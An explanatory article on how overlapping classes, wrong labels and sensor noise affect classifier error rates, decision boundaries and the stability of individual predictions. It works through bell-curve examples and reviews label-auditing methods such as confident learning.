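# How Noisy Labels and Sensors Make Classifier Decisions Unstable

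## Why some classes cannot be separated, and three ways an answer can be unstable

A classifier is a rule that uses measurements of a case to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes. The case may be a patient, a molecule or a photograph, and the classes may be "ill" and "healthy" or "toxic" and "harmless". The measurements are the case's features, and the class that someone has recorded for it is its label. Developers usually build a classifier by supervised learning, in which a program fits a rule that reproduces the labels of many cases well. They hope the rule will also work on cases nobody has labelled. When there are only two classes, usually numbered 0 and 1, the task is called binary classification.

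If each feature is an axis, every case is a point in a space, and the classifier divides that space among the classes. A decision boundary is the set of points where the answer changes from one class to another. A decision region is a connected set of points that all receive the same answer. Some sources define a region more broadly. *Discriminant Functions* (Shimodaira, 2020), a set of Edinburgh lecture notes, and Princeton's *Decision Boundaries* both count all the points assigned to one class as a single region, even if they lie in several separate pieces. The narrower definition is more useful for studying instability because it counts the many extra regions that form when the boundary between two classes breaks up.

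Many classifiers compute a score before they give an answer. The ideal score is the posterior, the probability that a case belongs to a class given its measured features. The posterior is a property of the population of cases, and a model's score only estimates it. These estimates can look accurate on average but be far off for individual cases. Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out in *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* that a model is perfectly calibrated if it gives every case the overall share of class 1 as its score, because its stated probabilities then match the observed frequencies. But such a model cannot distinguish one case from another.

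### Two overlapping bell curves

Some classes cannot be separated because their feature values overlap. For example, the only feature, x, might be the level of a substance in the blood, on a standardised scale, and class 1 might be a disease that tends to raise it. Suppose the two classes are equally common. In class 0, x follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. In class 1, the distribution has the same shape but a mean of 2. The curves overlap, so a reading of 1.3 can come from either class, and no analysis of x alone can determine which.

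Bayes' theorem does give the posterior, as class 1's share of the total density at x. Each density is proportional to exp(-(x - mean)²/2), and because the classes are equally common their frequencies cancel:

P(class 1 | x) = exp(-(x-2)²/2) / [exp(-(x-2)²/2) + exp(-x²/2)]

Dividing top and bottom by the numerator leaves a 1 on top and, underneath, 1 plus an exponential whose exponent is (x-2)²/2 - x²/2. The squares cancel, the exponent comes to -2(x-1), and so

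P(class 1 | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(-2(x-1)))

Lecture notes from UBC (2006) derive the same S-shaped curve for any number of features, provided both classes have the same spread. In the example, the curve passes through 50% at x = 1, midway between the means, and reaches 55% at x = 1.1 and 98.2% at x = 3.

The best rule picks the class with the higher posterior. As Shimodaira explains, a rule has to misclassify the cases of one class or the other at each value of x, so it makes the fewest errors by misclassifying whichever is rarer there. That puts the best boundary at x = 1, with errors on class 0 cases above 1 and class 1 cases below 1. The boundary is one standard deviation from each class's mean, and 15.9% of a normal distribution lies beyond that distance on one side, so the error rate is 15.9%.

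This figure is the Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can reach with the given features. For two classes the general formula, which Ushio and colleagues take as their starting point, is

Bayes error = average over all cases of min(posterior, 1 - posterior)

where the posterior is that of class 1. Even the best answer is wrong as often as the less likely class turns up, and the Bayes error averages that over the population. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* makes clear what the number is good for: the 2026 paper uses it to separate a deficiency of the model from the difficulty of the task. A model with a 16% error rate has almost nothing left to gain in the example. On a problem with a Bayes error of 2%, the same 16% would be poor work. (With real data nobody knows the two curves, and analysts have to estimate the overlap.)

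The Bayes error depends on the population as well as on the feature. If class 1 made up only one case in ten, the best boundary would move to about 2.1 and the Bayes error would fall to 7.0%, but answering 0 for everybody would be wrong only 10% of the time. Placing the boundary at 1 also counts both kinds of mistake as equally bad, and the best boundary would move again if one kind were worse.

### Overlap, wrong labels and imprecise sensors

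People use the word "noise" for three different troubles, and the remedies differ.

Classes overlap when identical measurements can come from different classes, as in the example. Even if every label were right and every sensor exact, the Bayes error would still be 15.9%. More cases of the same kind help a program place the boundary accurately at 1 but don't reduce the overlap. Adding a feature can reduce it. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, draw two classes that overlap along one feature and separate completely once they add a second. Often a new feature removes only part of the overlap. If the blood test in the example had a companion test with the same two bell curves, independent of the first within each class, the Bayes error would drop to 7.9%. A model with more features is also harder to fit and needs more data, as Hüllermeier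 and Waegeman note. Some of the uncertainty about the case therefore becomes uncertainty about where the boundary should run.

Label noise means wrong class labels in the data used to train, calibrate or test a classifier. *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise* (Diochnos, 2026) lists human error, ambiguity, faulty annotation pipelines and sensor failures among its causes. The error rate may be the same for all cases (uniform noise), or vary with the true class (class-dependent noise) or the features (feature-dependent noise). *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) derives how any of these changes the probabilities a model learns. At a given x, the share of cases labelled 1 equals the true probability of class 1, plus the probability of a false 1, minus the probability of a false 0.

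Suppose annotators get one label in ten wrong, whatever the class. At x = 3, 88.6% of cases are then labelled 1, although the true posterior is 98.2%. A million more labels from the same annotators would only make the estimate of 88.6% more precise, which is why Gruber and colleagues class this as a bias that a larger sample cannot reduce. Reducing it requires more accurate labels. The pattern of the errors determines whether the boundary also moves.

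Measurement noise is random or systematic error in the features, for example from a sensor, so x is wrong even though the label is right. If the instrument adds a random error with standard deviation 0.5 to every reading, both bell curves widen and the lowest reachable error rate rises from 15.9% to 18.6%. A perfect instrument would bring it back only to 15.9%. More training data would not undo any of this increase, because the new readings would be just as noisy. The line between measurement noise and overlap is not sharp, though. Gruber and colleagues treat a missing feature as the limiting case of a badly measured one, because as the error grows, the feature carries less information about the class, until it is no more useful than a feature that was left out.

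Much of the literature instead divides uncertainty into "aleatoric" (chance in the world) and "epistemic" (lack of knowledge). *JUCAL* (2026), which presents a method for calibrating both kinds together, classes label noise and class overlap as aleatoric, because the uncertainty they cause would remain even for someone who knew the true distribution. This grouping is reasonable for theory but less useful for deciding how to spend a budget, since relabelling fixes label noise but not class overlap.

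The labels "reducible" and "irreducible" have the same problem. Gruber and colleagues observe that the roll of a die is pure chance until somebody measures its starting position and every turn it makes. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves more generally that some uncertainty stays the same however much data one collects from the usual source, but disappears with a single observation of another kind. It therefore makes sense to ask whether an uncertainty is reducible only after specifying what kind of observation is available.

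### Unstable answers

The Bayes error concerns how often answers are wrong, which is separate from whether they are unstable. An answer is unstable if some accidental difference in the process that produced it would have changed it. A program that always answers 1 is perfectly stable, but in the example it is wrong half the time.

One kind of instability comes from the training labels. If a different annotator labels the data or someone corrects a batch of records, the program learns from different labels and puts the boundary somewhere else, say at 1.2.

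Another kind of instability occurs when someone measures the same object again and the new reading falls on the other side of the decision boundary, even though the classifier has not changed.

The remaining kind of instability appears when developers retrain the model, either on a fresh sample of cases from the same population or on the same cases with a different random starting point. It can occur even if the labels are no worse than before. Consider a very simple program that places the boundary halfway between the average x of 50 training cases from class 0 and the average x of 50 from class 1. When the program is retrained many times on fresh samples, the boundary scatters around 1 with a standard deviation of 0.1. With 5,000 cases from each class, the standard deviation falls to 0.01. More data reduces this instability but does not change the overlap between the classes. At x = 1.1,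 the answer settles at class 1 but is still wrong 45% of the time.

A flip rate is the share of cases whose answer changes after re-measurement or after retraining, and it means little unless the paper states which of the two it used.

In the example, the best classifier answers 1 at both x = 1.1 and x = 3, but the two answers are not equally unstable.

| | Case at x = 1.1 | Case at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
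| Chance that the answer 1 is wrong | 45% | 1.8% |
| Answer if changed labels move the boundary to 1.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Repeat readings that give the answer 0 (true value as shown, sensor error of standard deviation 0.2) | 31% | practically none |
| Retrained models that answer 0 (50 training cases per class) | 16% | practically none |

The classifier's accuracy is 84.1%, but that figure overstates how far to trust the first of these two answers by a wide margin and understates it for the second. It also does not measure stability. Accuracy is a poor way to detect that a boundary has moved. By symmetry, a model with its boundary at 0.8 and another with its boundary at 1.2 have exactly the same error rate, 16.3%, which is within half a point of the best possible. Yet they give opposite answers on 9.7% of all cases. The cases between the two boundaries are close to fifty-fifty, so each model is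 right on about half of them, and the gains and losses from moving the boundary cancel in the average.

The same thing happens with real data. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (Prastalo and Jablonka, 2026) compared pairs of classifiers trained on random resamples of the same training set, for each of nine chemistry datasets. The accuracies within a pair differed by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points on average, but the answers differed on 8.0% to 21.8% of test cases. The highest rate of disagreement came from a dataset on the heat stability of porous crystals, where accuracy differed by only 1.5 points. The datasets were small, with about 300 to 4,700 training cases, and resampling a training set only approximates collecting a new one, so the exact rates may not carry over to larger problems.

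Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, examined where on the risk scale decisions change when a model is retrained. They simulated patients whose true risk they knew and retrained each of five models 100 times on new samples of 500. Every model's average accuracy was between 72.4% and 73.8%. For patients with a true risk of 40% to 50%, just under the decision threshold of about 53%, the middle 95% of risk estimates spanned 26 percentage points for a logistic regression (a simple model with an S-shaped curve like the one above) and 49 for a neural network with two hidden layers. The share of changed decisions fell sharply towards zero away from the threshold, the same contrast as between x = 1.1 and x = 3.

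An unstable score makes the decision unstable only if the score can cross the threshold. In their data on real heart-attack patients, the neural network's estimates varied a great deal for high-risk patients, but the threshold was only 7%, so much of that variation changed no decision.

For many uses, none of this matters much, because the error can be undone. If a spam filter changes its answer on a borderline message, the owner can still retrieve the message. When an action is irreversible, it depends on a single answer that could have been different with another reading or another trained model, and good average accuracy doesn't remove that risk. Gruber and colleagues write that reducing uncertainty leads to better decisions if the decision can wait. A second reading can only help if it is taken before the irreversible action.

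## Measuring how many labels are wrong and how far the classes overlap

In the bell-curve example, the error rates were known from the start. With real data, an analyst has only features and labels. Wrong labels and class overlap look alike in such data because both put cases labeled as one class among cases labeled as the other. To measure them separately, somebody has to re-examine some of the cases.

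### Relabelling a random sample

The most direct check is to draw cases at random and have several people label them again without seeing the original label. If there is a stronger reference test, such as a biopsy for a growth first labelled from a photograph, the analyst can compare the labels with its results instead. The sample has to be random because the error rate among suspicious-looking cases is a poor estimate of the rate among the rest. *A multi-task and explainable swin transformer framework for cross-scale computational pathology* describes a check of this kind, in which two pathologists reviewed 1,555 randomly chosen training images of gastrointestinal cancer. Their judgements and the original labels had a Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.82.

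If a share e of the labels is wrong, the estimate of e from n relabelled cases has a standard error of √(e(1-e)/n). With 10% of labels wrong and 400 cases relabelled, that is 1.5 percentage points, so a 95% interval runs from about 7% to 13%. Narrower intervals require more relabelling. In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) used 33,403 wildlife records from Kenya to test how many an expert must review to estimate the error rate to within 2 points. The usual normal approximation needed 1,481 reviews, and a bound that assumes nothing about the errors needed 4,154. Their own method, which mostly selects records from groups where the error rate is still uncertain, needed a median of 603. Its interval stays valid whenever the auditor stops.

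An overall error rate can hide a serious problem in a single class. Suppose one patient in ten has a disease, and annotators never miss it but wrongly label 5% of the healthy patients as ill. Only 4.5% of all labels are wrong, but 31% of the "ill" labels are. The analyst should therefore tabulate the original labels against the corrected ones and calculate the error rate for each class and direction. In the Kenyan data, the direction of the errors had financial consequences because payments to landowners depend on a biodiversity score. That score was 8.16 with the original labels and 4.94 with the corrected ones. Lin and colleagues explain that labelling cattle as lions adds a rare species, whereas confusing two common species may barely change the score.

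The next step is to check whether the errors concentrate near the decision boundary. In *Boundary Mass in Feature Space as a Label-Budget Diagnostic for Representations*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) measure how crowded the boundary is. They fit a linear classifier on one part of the data, compute how far each case in another part lies from its boundary, and count the cases inside a narrow strip. To learn whether labels are worse there, the analyst has to compare the relabelled cases inside the strip with those outside.

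A simple random sample usually contains too few cases near the boundary for that comparison. In the bell-curve example, 9.7% of cases lie within 0.2 of the boundary, so a sample of 400 would include about 39 of them. If a fifth of those labels were wrong, the estimated error rate for this strip would have a standard error of more than 6 points. Drawing extra cases from the strip and then weighting each group by its true share of the data works better. *SynthAVE* (2026), which audits product labels for online shops, applies this weighting to two groups. Labels in the agreement group made up 88.9% of the data and had an estimated error rate of 2.37%, and an expert had corrected all the disputed ones, so the overall rate was 0.889 × 2.37% + 0.111 × 0% = 2.1%. The 0% assumes that this single expert made no mistakes, but nobody measured the expert's error rate.

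### Estimating the Bayes error from annotators' votes

When several annotators label the same case, the share who choose class 1 is called a soft label. If soft labels equalled the true posteriors p, averaging min(p, 1-p) over the cases would estimate the Bayes error. For four cases with soft labels of 0.98, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.20, the average of 0.02, 0.10, 0.45 and 0.20 gives an estimate of 19%. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) introduced this estimator and proved that it is correct on average when the soft labels are exact. The estimator requires no features or trained model. For more than two classes, Jeong, Cardone and Dytso, in *Demystifying the Optimal Performance of Multi-Class Classification*, average one minus the largest share.

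Real soft labels come from a handful of votes, and this makes the estimate too low. With a single annotator every soft label is 0 or 1, so the estimated Bayes error is zero whatever the data. With three annotators the smaller share can only be 0 or a third, even at x = 1.1 in the bell-curve example, where it should be 45%. If each vote in that example were an independent draw from the posterior, the estimate would come out as follows:

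| Annotators per case | Average estimate of the Bayes error (true value 15.9%) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 11.2% |
| 5 | 13.2% |
| 50 | about 15.6% |

Collecting more votes per case reduces the shortfall, but adding more cases does not, because the shortfall is the same in every batch. Ushio and colleagues prove that with independent votes the average estimate never exceeds the true Bayes error, and that as votes are added the shortfall shrinks quickly for cases far from the boundary and slowly for cases on it. They test their bound on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs with about 50 votes each, after regrouping the ten classes into animals and everything else. The bound limits the shortfall to 0.28 percentage points, whereas the best earlier bound allowed 55.7 points, which made it useless in practice.

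Votes can also be biased, and then the estimate is wrong even with a very large number of them. Suppose every annotator in the bell-curve example picks the wrong class one time in ten, on top of the real overlap. Each soft label becomes 0.1 + 0.8p, and the estimate settles at 22.7%. The annotators' mistakes add 6.8 points that are indistinguishable from overlap in the estimate.

CIFAR-10H had a similar problem. The people who voted saw shrunken photographs, which made the task harder than it had been for the original labellers. Ushio and colleagues show that the resulting estimate of the Bayes error was higher than the 0.05% error rate of an existing image classifier. No classifier can beat the Bayes error on the whole population, so this strongly suggests that the votes contain too much doubt. Comparing an estimate of the Bayes error with the error rates of existing classifiers is a useful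 check.

Their remedy is isotonic calibration, which sorts the cases by soft label and then replaces the soft labels with the non-decreasing sequence that best fits one ordinary label per case. The corrected estimate approaches the true Bayes error as the number of cases grows, provided that the soft labels rank the cases correctly and the ordinary labels are sound. Mistakes in the ordinary labels would bias the estimate again.

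### Finding wrong labels automatically

Relabelling a sample gives an error rate but leaves most of the wrong labels in place. Analysts often use confident learning to find them. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang built this method from several older ideas in *Confident Learning* (2019) and released it as software. It needs only the given labels and predicted probabilities from any classifier that produces them.

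1. Split the data into parts, train the classifier on all but one, and predict the class probabilities of the part left out. Repeat until every case has probabilities from a model that never saw its label.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the cases that carry its label. This average is the threshold for the class.
3. Count a case as confidently in a class if its probability for that class reaches the threshold. If several classes qualify, take the most probable. If none does, leave the case out of the count.
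4. Tabulate the given labels against the confident classes, and scale each row up to the full number of cases with that label. The cells where the two disagree give the estimated number of wrong labels of each kind.
5. Rank the suspects by how far the probability of the given label falls below that of the best alternative, then delete them or send them to a reviewer.

A model might give a photograph labelled "fox" a probability of 0.9 of being a dog. If the threshold for dogs is 0.8, the method counts the photograph as a dog mislabelled as a fox. Each class has its own threshold because a model may be overconfident about one class and underconfident about another. The thresholds also make the method tolerant of inaccurate probabilities, since an error changes the count only if it moves a probability across the threshold.

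The bell-curve example shows how the count works when classes overlap. Suppose 1,000 cases are labelled 0 and 1,000 are labelled 1, with one label in ten wrong in each group. If the classifier has learned the probabilities of these noisy labels perfectly, both thresholds are 0.68. A reading above 1.47 is then confidently class 1, and a reading below 0.53 is confidently class 0.

| Given label | Confidently class 0 | Confidently class 1 | Neither |
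|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 638 | 134 | 228 |
| 1 | 134 | 638 | 228 |

In each row, 134 of the 772 confident cases contradict their label, so the method estimates that about 17% of labels are wrong, when the true figure is 10%. Of the 134 cases in the top row, 70 are mislabelled and the other 64 are healthy patients with high readings. The method misses another 30 wrong labels because the readings are unremarkable or fit the wrong label.

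This is consistent with the theory. Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method finds every wrong label exactly if two conditions hold: the chance of a mistake depends only on a case's true class, and the predicted probabilities put each case on the correct side of the thresholds. Overlapping classes break the second condition even if the model is perfect, because a healthy patient and an ill one who both have a reading of 1.8 get the same probabilities.

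Other detectors use different signals and have the same weakness. Xu, Fan and Xu (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, follow how badly a network fits each case over the course of training. In a set of retinal photographs their method picked out 980 images, 9.1% of the total, for physicians to review. That is the size of the review list, which can differ a lot from the number of errors. (Retraining on several plausible versions of the labels is a related technique, but it looks for answers that depend on chance.)

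### What audits have found

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten widely used test sets of images, text and sound. Five crowd workers then reviewed each flagged label, or only a sample of them in the two largest sets. A label counted as an error if fewer than three workers agreed with it. The estimated error rate averaged 3.3% and ranged from 0.15% for MNIST (handwritten digits) to 10.1% for QuickDraw (sketches). On average, only 51% of the flagged labels that were checked turned out to be errors, so deleting all flagged labels without review would have removed almost as many acceptable labels as wrong ones.

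These rates are minimums, because nobody checked the cases that the software had passed. For ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the 2021 audit found 5.8% of the 50,000 validation labels wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had seven trained annotators recheck all the images and found about 12% of the labels wrong. They also found that a third of the images show objects from more than one class and that 3.8% show none of the 1,000 classes. The annotators had to revise the guidelines and class definitions repeatedly, because they discovered many of the problems only as they worked. Human relabelling has also provided data for testing auditing methods. Lin and colleagues tested theirs on CIFAR-10N, Wei and colleagues' 2022 relabelling of the CIFAR-10 photographs.

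Detection software can miss most of the errors. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports a review of 40,000 scanned document pages in which 11.8% of the labels were wrong or doubtful. Confident learning, run with eleven different models, estimated the share at 2.0% to 6.0%, and at its default settings it found less than a quarter of these labels. Flagging every page where the model disagreed with the label found at most 38.4% of them. On the bad pages this rule missed, the models predicted the same category that the reviewers had rejected or doubted, probably because the mistakes are systematic and the models had learned them from the other labels. Confident learning overestimated the error rate in the bell-curve example because of overlap and greatly underestimated it here, so its output is a poor substitute for a relabelled random sample.

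The medical audits are smaller, and some of their results are worse. For *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), two experts each reviewed 120 X-rays from each of two public collections, MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Each expert agreed with fewer than 60% of the labels. Agreement that low is a serious warning, but it doesn't give an error rate for either full collection, because each sample contained 20 images for each of six labels, regardless of how common the labels are.

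*Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined a 1,047-question test of medical calculations. Automated agents recalculated the answers, and a new answer counted only if a large majority of the agents agreed on it. The new answer differed from the official one by more than 5% for 220 questions, and the agents concluded that another 66 had no valid answer. Together these make up 27.3% of the test. The agents could not settle 160 other questions, so the true error rate may be higher.

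Tests for general language models have similar faults, and methods for flagging them again vary widely in accuracy. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models chose the same "wrong" answer. A language model with access to authoritative sources checked 998 of these and found the official answer wrong in 23.8% and right in 65.4%, so in most cases the models had given the same incorrect answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) instead flags questions on which stronger models do worse than weaker ones. Of the flagged questions, 81% were "mislabeled or subjective", against 3% of the others. This category combines mistakes with matters of opinion, which is acceptable for repairing a test, but measuring overlap requires separating them.

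### A mistake or an ambiguous case

Suppose 90% of patients with a certain reading are labeled "ill". Either all of them are ill and the annotators mislabel one in ten, or the annotators are always right and one patient in ten is healthy. With one label per patient, these two situations produce identical data, however many patients there are. But the right decision depends on which one is true. If all the patients are ill, treating all of them is right, but in the second situation one treatment in ten would go to a healthy person.

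Frénay and Kabán note in *A Comprehensive Introduction to Label Noise* that some researchers consider it impossible to detect label noise without making assumptions. They cite a statistical model in which infinitely many combinations of true labels and error rates explain the data equally well. Methods that choose one combination must therefore add an assumption. For example, Liu, Jin and Han (2026), in *Label Noise Cleaning for Supervised Classification via Bernoulli Random Sampling*, train classifiers on many random subsets and look for cases whose presence raises the average error. Their theory assumes that mislabelled and correctly labelled cases have the same distribution of features. That rules out mistakes that cluster near the boundary between classes, where one would most expect annotators to go wrong.

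Repeated votes help distinguish label errors from class overlap, but they don't always settle the question. If annotators see more than the classifier does, such as the patient's full history, and independently give the same answer, the label is probably right and the overlap lies in the classifier's features. If they disagree, one of them may have made a mistake, or the evidence may be insufficient. In the chest X-ray audit, the two experts disagreed on 47 images, about 20% of the total. In 40 of those, one expert accepted the disease label while the other saw no finding or could not make out the disease, which the paper attributes to image quality. In the audit by Northcutt and colleagues, some corrections were wrong even though all five workers had agreed on them.

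The rule for counting errors therefore affects the result. In the same audit, 725 film reviews counted as mislabelled, but for 552 of them no majority of workers agreed on the correct label. Many of those reviews may simply be mixed. *CleanPatrick* (2025), a test of cleaning tools on skin photographs, counts a label as wrong only if it is clearly incompatible with the image. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) similarly bases its count on objects with average annotator scores above 0.75 or below 0.25 and leaves out the uncertain ones in between. These rules give a more trustworthy count of plain mistakes, but the analyst should keep the excluded cases and their votes because they are needed to estimate the overlap.

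In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) measured how label errors overlap with hard cases in ImageNet, using the new labels from Volkov and colleagues. Of the images that all 66 classifiers in the study got wrong, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images. Failure by every classifier is therefore good evidence of a wrong label, but 39% of these images were labelled correctly. By the paper's figures, these images also account for only about a fifth of all the wrong labels in the set. The new labels are themselves uncertain, because an earlier relabelling of the same images puts the overall error rate at 15.7%, and the two relabellings disagree about whether the original label is right on 14% of images.

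Deleting suspected label errors without checking them does the most damage where classes overlap. In the bell-curve example, now with 1,000 healthy and 1,000 ill patients and no wrong labels, confident learning sets both thresholds at 0.78. It flags 53 healthy patients with readings above 1.62 and 53 ill patients with equally misleading low readings, and estimates that about 7.5% of the labels are wrong. If the analyst deletes the flagged cases, the error rate of the best boundary appears to fall from 15.9% to 11.2%, but the boundary would still misclassify 15.9% of new patients. Frénay and Kabán warn that a simpler filter, which deletes every training case that a classifier gets wrong, may remove too many. In this example, it would leave two perfectly separated classes and an apparent Bayes error of zero.

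The cleaning harms individual predictions more than the averages indicate. It leaves no healthy patient with a reading above 1.62 in the data, so a model trained on that data will predict that a patient at 1.7 is almost certainly ill. But one in five patients at that reading is healthy. If the treatment is irreversible, the decision depends on this chance that the patient is healthy, and the cleaning has hidden it. Deleting the same cases from the test data would hide it from the evaluation as well.

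It is safer to have people review the suspect labels, correct only the clear mistakes and keep the difficult cases. Guo tried this on the 5,735 ImageNet images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers got wrong. In both relabellings, 444 of these images showed only the labelled class. A separate group of 36 models reached only 44% accuracy on those 444, so the images were hard even though their labels were right.

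## Predicting which way wrong labels move the boundary

From an audit's error rates for each class and direction, an analyst can calculate where the boundary will go before anyone trains a model. The calculation assumes a learner that has plenty of data and correctly estimates the probabilities of the labels it sees. Some common methods don't do this, and their boundaries end up elsewhere. (Very flexible models can also reproduce every wrong label individually, which is the subject of the next section.)

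### Errors at the same rate everywhere

Suppose annotators get every label wrong with the same probability r, and let p be the true posterior of class 1 at some x. A case at x carries the label 1 if it belongs to class 1 and the annotator was right, which has probability (1-r)p, or if it belongs to class 0 and the annotator was wrong, which has probability r(1-p). The learner therefore sees

noisy posterior = (1-r)p + r(1-p) = (1-2r)p + r

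Subtracting one half from both sides gives

noisy posterior - 1/2 = (1-2r)(p - 1/2)

If r is below one half, the noisy posterior is above one half exactly where p is, so the boundary does not move. In the bell-curve example, it stays at 1 whether annotators get 10% or 40% of the labels wrong. The errors only squeeze the probabilities towards one half, into the range 10% to 90% when 10% of labels are wrong and 40% to 60% when 40% are. This affects rules with a different threshold, which a later section covers. For example, if 10% of labels are wrong, a rule that acts only above 95% would never act.

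Uniform noise also preserves the ranking of classifiers by error rate. A classifier with true error rate e disagrees with a noisy label if the classifier is wrong and the label right, or the other way round. The chance of that is (1-r)e + r(1-e), so

error rate on noisy labels = r + (1-2r)e

Diochnos credits this result to Angluin and Laird (1988) and points out that it holds even when no available classifier is perfect. The boundary at 1 has a true error rate of 15.9%, and the boundary at 1.2 has 16.3%. Measured against labels that are wrong 10% of the time, the rates are 22.7% and 23.1%, so the boundary at 1 still has the lower error rate, by a slightly smaller margin.

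That smaller distance is the price of uniform noise. The gap between two classifiers shrinks by the factor 1-2r, and detecting a gap that is s times as large takes about 1/s² times as many cases. The training set must therefore grow by a factor of about 1/(1-2r)². This comes to 1.6 when 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 at 20%, 6.3 at 30% and 25 at 40%. Diochnos proves that the following number of cases n is enough for a learner that picks the candidate with the fewest disagreements:

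n ≥ 2 ln(2H/δ) / (ε²(1-2r)²)

Here H is the number of candidate classifiers, ε is the true error rate that the result must stay below, and δ is the accepted chance of failure. The theorem assumes that one of the candidates is perfect. With 1,000 candidates and ε and δ both set to 5%, it requires about 8,500 cases when the labels are clean and 23,500 when 20% of them are wrong, though sharper bounds require fewer.

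When one of the candidate classifiers is perfect, it disagrees with the labels only where they are wrong, so the lowest disagreement rate among the candidates gives the labelling error rate r. Diochnos describes a way to use this to find an upper bound on r, which is to try guesses of 1/4, 3/8, 7/16 and so on until some candidate's disagreement rate is safely below the guess. When the classes overlap, the lowest disagreement rate also includes disagreements caused by the overlap, so the analyst still needs a relabelled sample to estimate r.

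### Errors that favour one class

Let a be the share of class 1 cases that annotators label 0, and b the share of class 0 cases that they label 1. The same reasoning then gives the formula that Zhu, Zhang and Ren (2026) use in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*:

noisy posterior = (1-a-b)p + b

The probability that the noisy label is 1 crosses one half where p = (1/2 - b)/(1-a-b). If a and b are equal, the crossing stays at p = 1/2 and the boundary does not move. If a is larger than b, the learner answers 1 only above a threshold higher than p = 1/2, so the region it assigns to class 1 shrinks.

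Suppose annotators in the bell-curve example miss 20% of the ill patients and never call a healthy one ill. The noisy posterior is then 0.8p, which reaches one half at x = 1.26, where p is 62.5%. The table compares this with other patterns of error. Its last three columns show performance on correctly labelled patients.

| Wrong training labels | Share of all labels | Boundary | Class 1 missed | Class 0 called 1 | Total error |
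|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 10% of each class | 10% | 1.00 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 20% of class 1 | 10% | 1.26 | 22.8% | 10.5% | 16.6% |
| 40% of class 1 | 20% | 1.80 | 42.3% | 3.6% | 22.9% |
| Half of class 1 between x = 1 and x = 1.5 | 3.7% | 1.50 | 30.9% | 6.7% | 18.8% |

The second and third rows have the same number of wrong labels, but only the one-sided errors move the boundary. They raise the share of missed patients by almost half, while total error rises by less than a percentage point because there are fewer false alarms. If a missed patient suffers permanent harm, total error fails to reflect most of the damage. If annotators label at least half of class 1 as 0, the noisy posterior for class 1 cannot exceed one half, so the classifier predicts 0 for every patient.

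Testing on labels from the same annotators makes this worse because the test can favour the wrong boundary. If they also miss 20% of the ill patients in the test set, the shifted boundary at 1.26 has a measured error rate of 22.1%, compared with 22.7% for the correct boundary at 1.

The rates a and b are measured within the true classes, and confusing them with the share of wrong labels in each labelled group leads to bad predictions. In the earlier example with one patient in ten ill, 31% of the "ill" labels were false, but b, the share of healthy patients labelled ill, was only 5%. With the two bell curves, a 5% rate moves the boundary only from 2.10 to 2.05.

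### Errors that depend on the case

Annotators usually find some cases harder than others, so a and b vary with x. The formula still holds at each point with the local values of a and b. In the last row of the table, annotators mislabel half of the class 1 cases between 1 and 1.5 and no other cases. The true posterior in that strip is at most 73%, so the noisy posterior is at most 37%, and the boundary moves to 1.5. Fewer than 4% of all labels are wrong, and 1.5% would be enough to move the boundary that far if the errors were spread over the strip in just the right proportions.

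Cannings, Fan and Samworth (2018), in *Classification with imperfect training labels*, give the exact condition for the best answer at a point to survive. For a point on the class 1 side of the boundary it is

a - b < (2p-1)(1-a-b)

where a and b are the local rates. The right-hand side is close to zero near the boundary, so even a small imbalance can change the answer there. If annotators err only by missing class 1, they change the best answer at x = 1.1 once they miss 9% of the class 1 cases. At x = 3 they would have to miss 49%.

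If each class is mislabeled as the other at the same rate at every point, and that rate is always below one half, the boundary stays where it was, even if the rate varies between points. Annotators can therefore make more errors near the boundary without moving it, as long as the rates remain equal in both directions and below one half. An audit of the cases near the boundary should record the direction of the errors as well as their number.

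With more than two classes, it also matters which classes the wrong labels go to. In *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*, Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) calculate a "tipping point", the error rate at which accuracy collapses. If there are c classes and errors are spread evenly over the c-1 wrong ones, the tipping point is (c-1)/c, or 90% for ten classes, because the correct label remains the most common one until then. If all the errors in each class go to a single wrong label, the tipping point falls to 50%.

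They found the same pattern on the CIFAR-10 photographs with 60% of the training labels wrong. A network trained on data cleaned by confident learning reached 81.7% accuracy when the mislabeled images in each class were spread across five wrong labels, but only 21.7% when they all had the same wrong label. With 40% of the labels wrong, the accuracies were 86.7% and 83.4%.

The 50% figure is too optimistic for overlapping classes. Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) prove in *Label Noise* that the best answers stay the same for every possible dataset only if wrong labels spread evenly over all the other classes. Consider a photograph that has a 40% chance of showing a cat, 35% a dog and 25% a fox. Annotators mislabel a fifth of each class, calling cats and dogs foxes and calling foxes dogs. The label "fox" then has a probability of 35%, "dog" 33% and "cat" 32%, so an error rate of 20% changes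 the best answer from "cat" to "fox". If the classes don't overlap, the true label only has to remain the most common one at every point.

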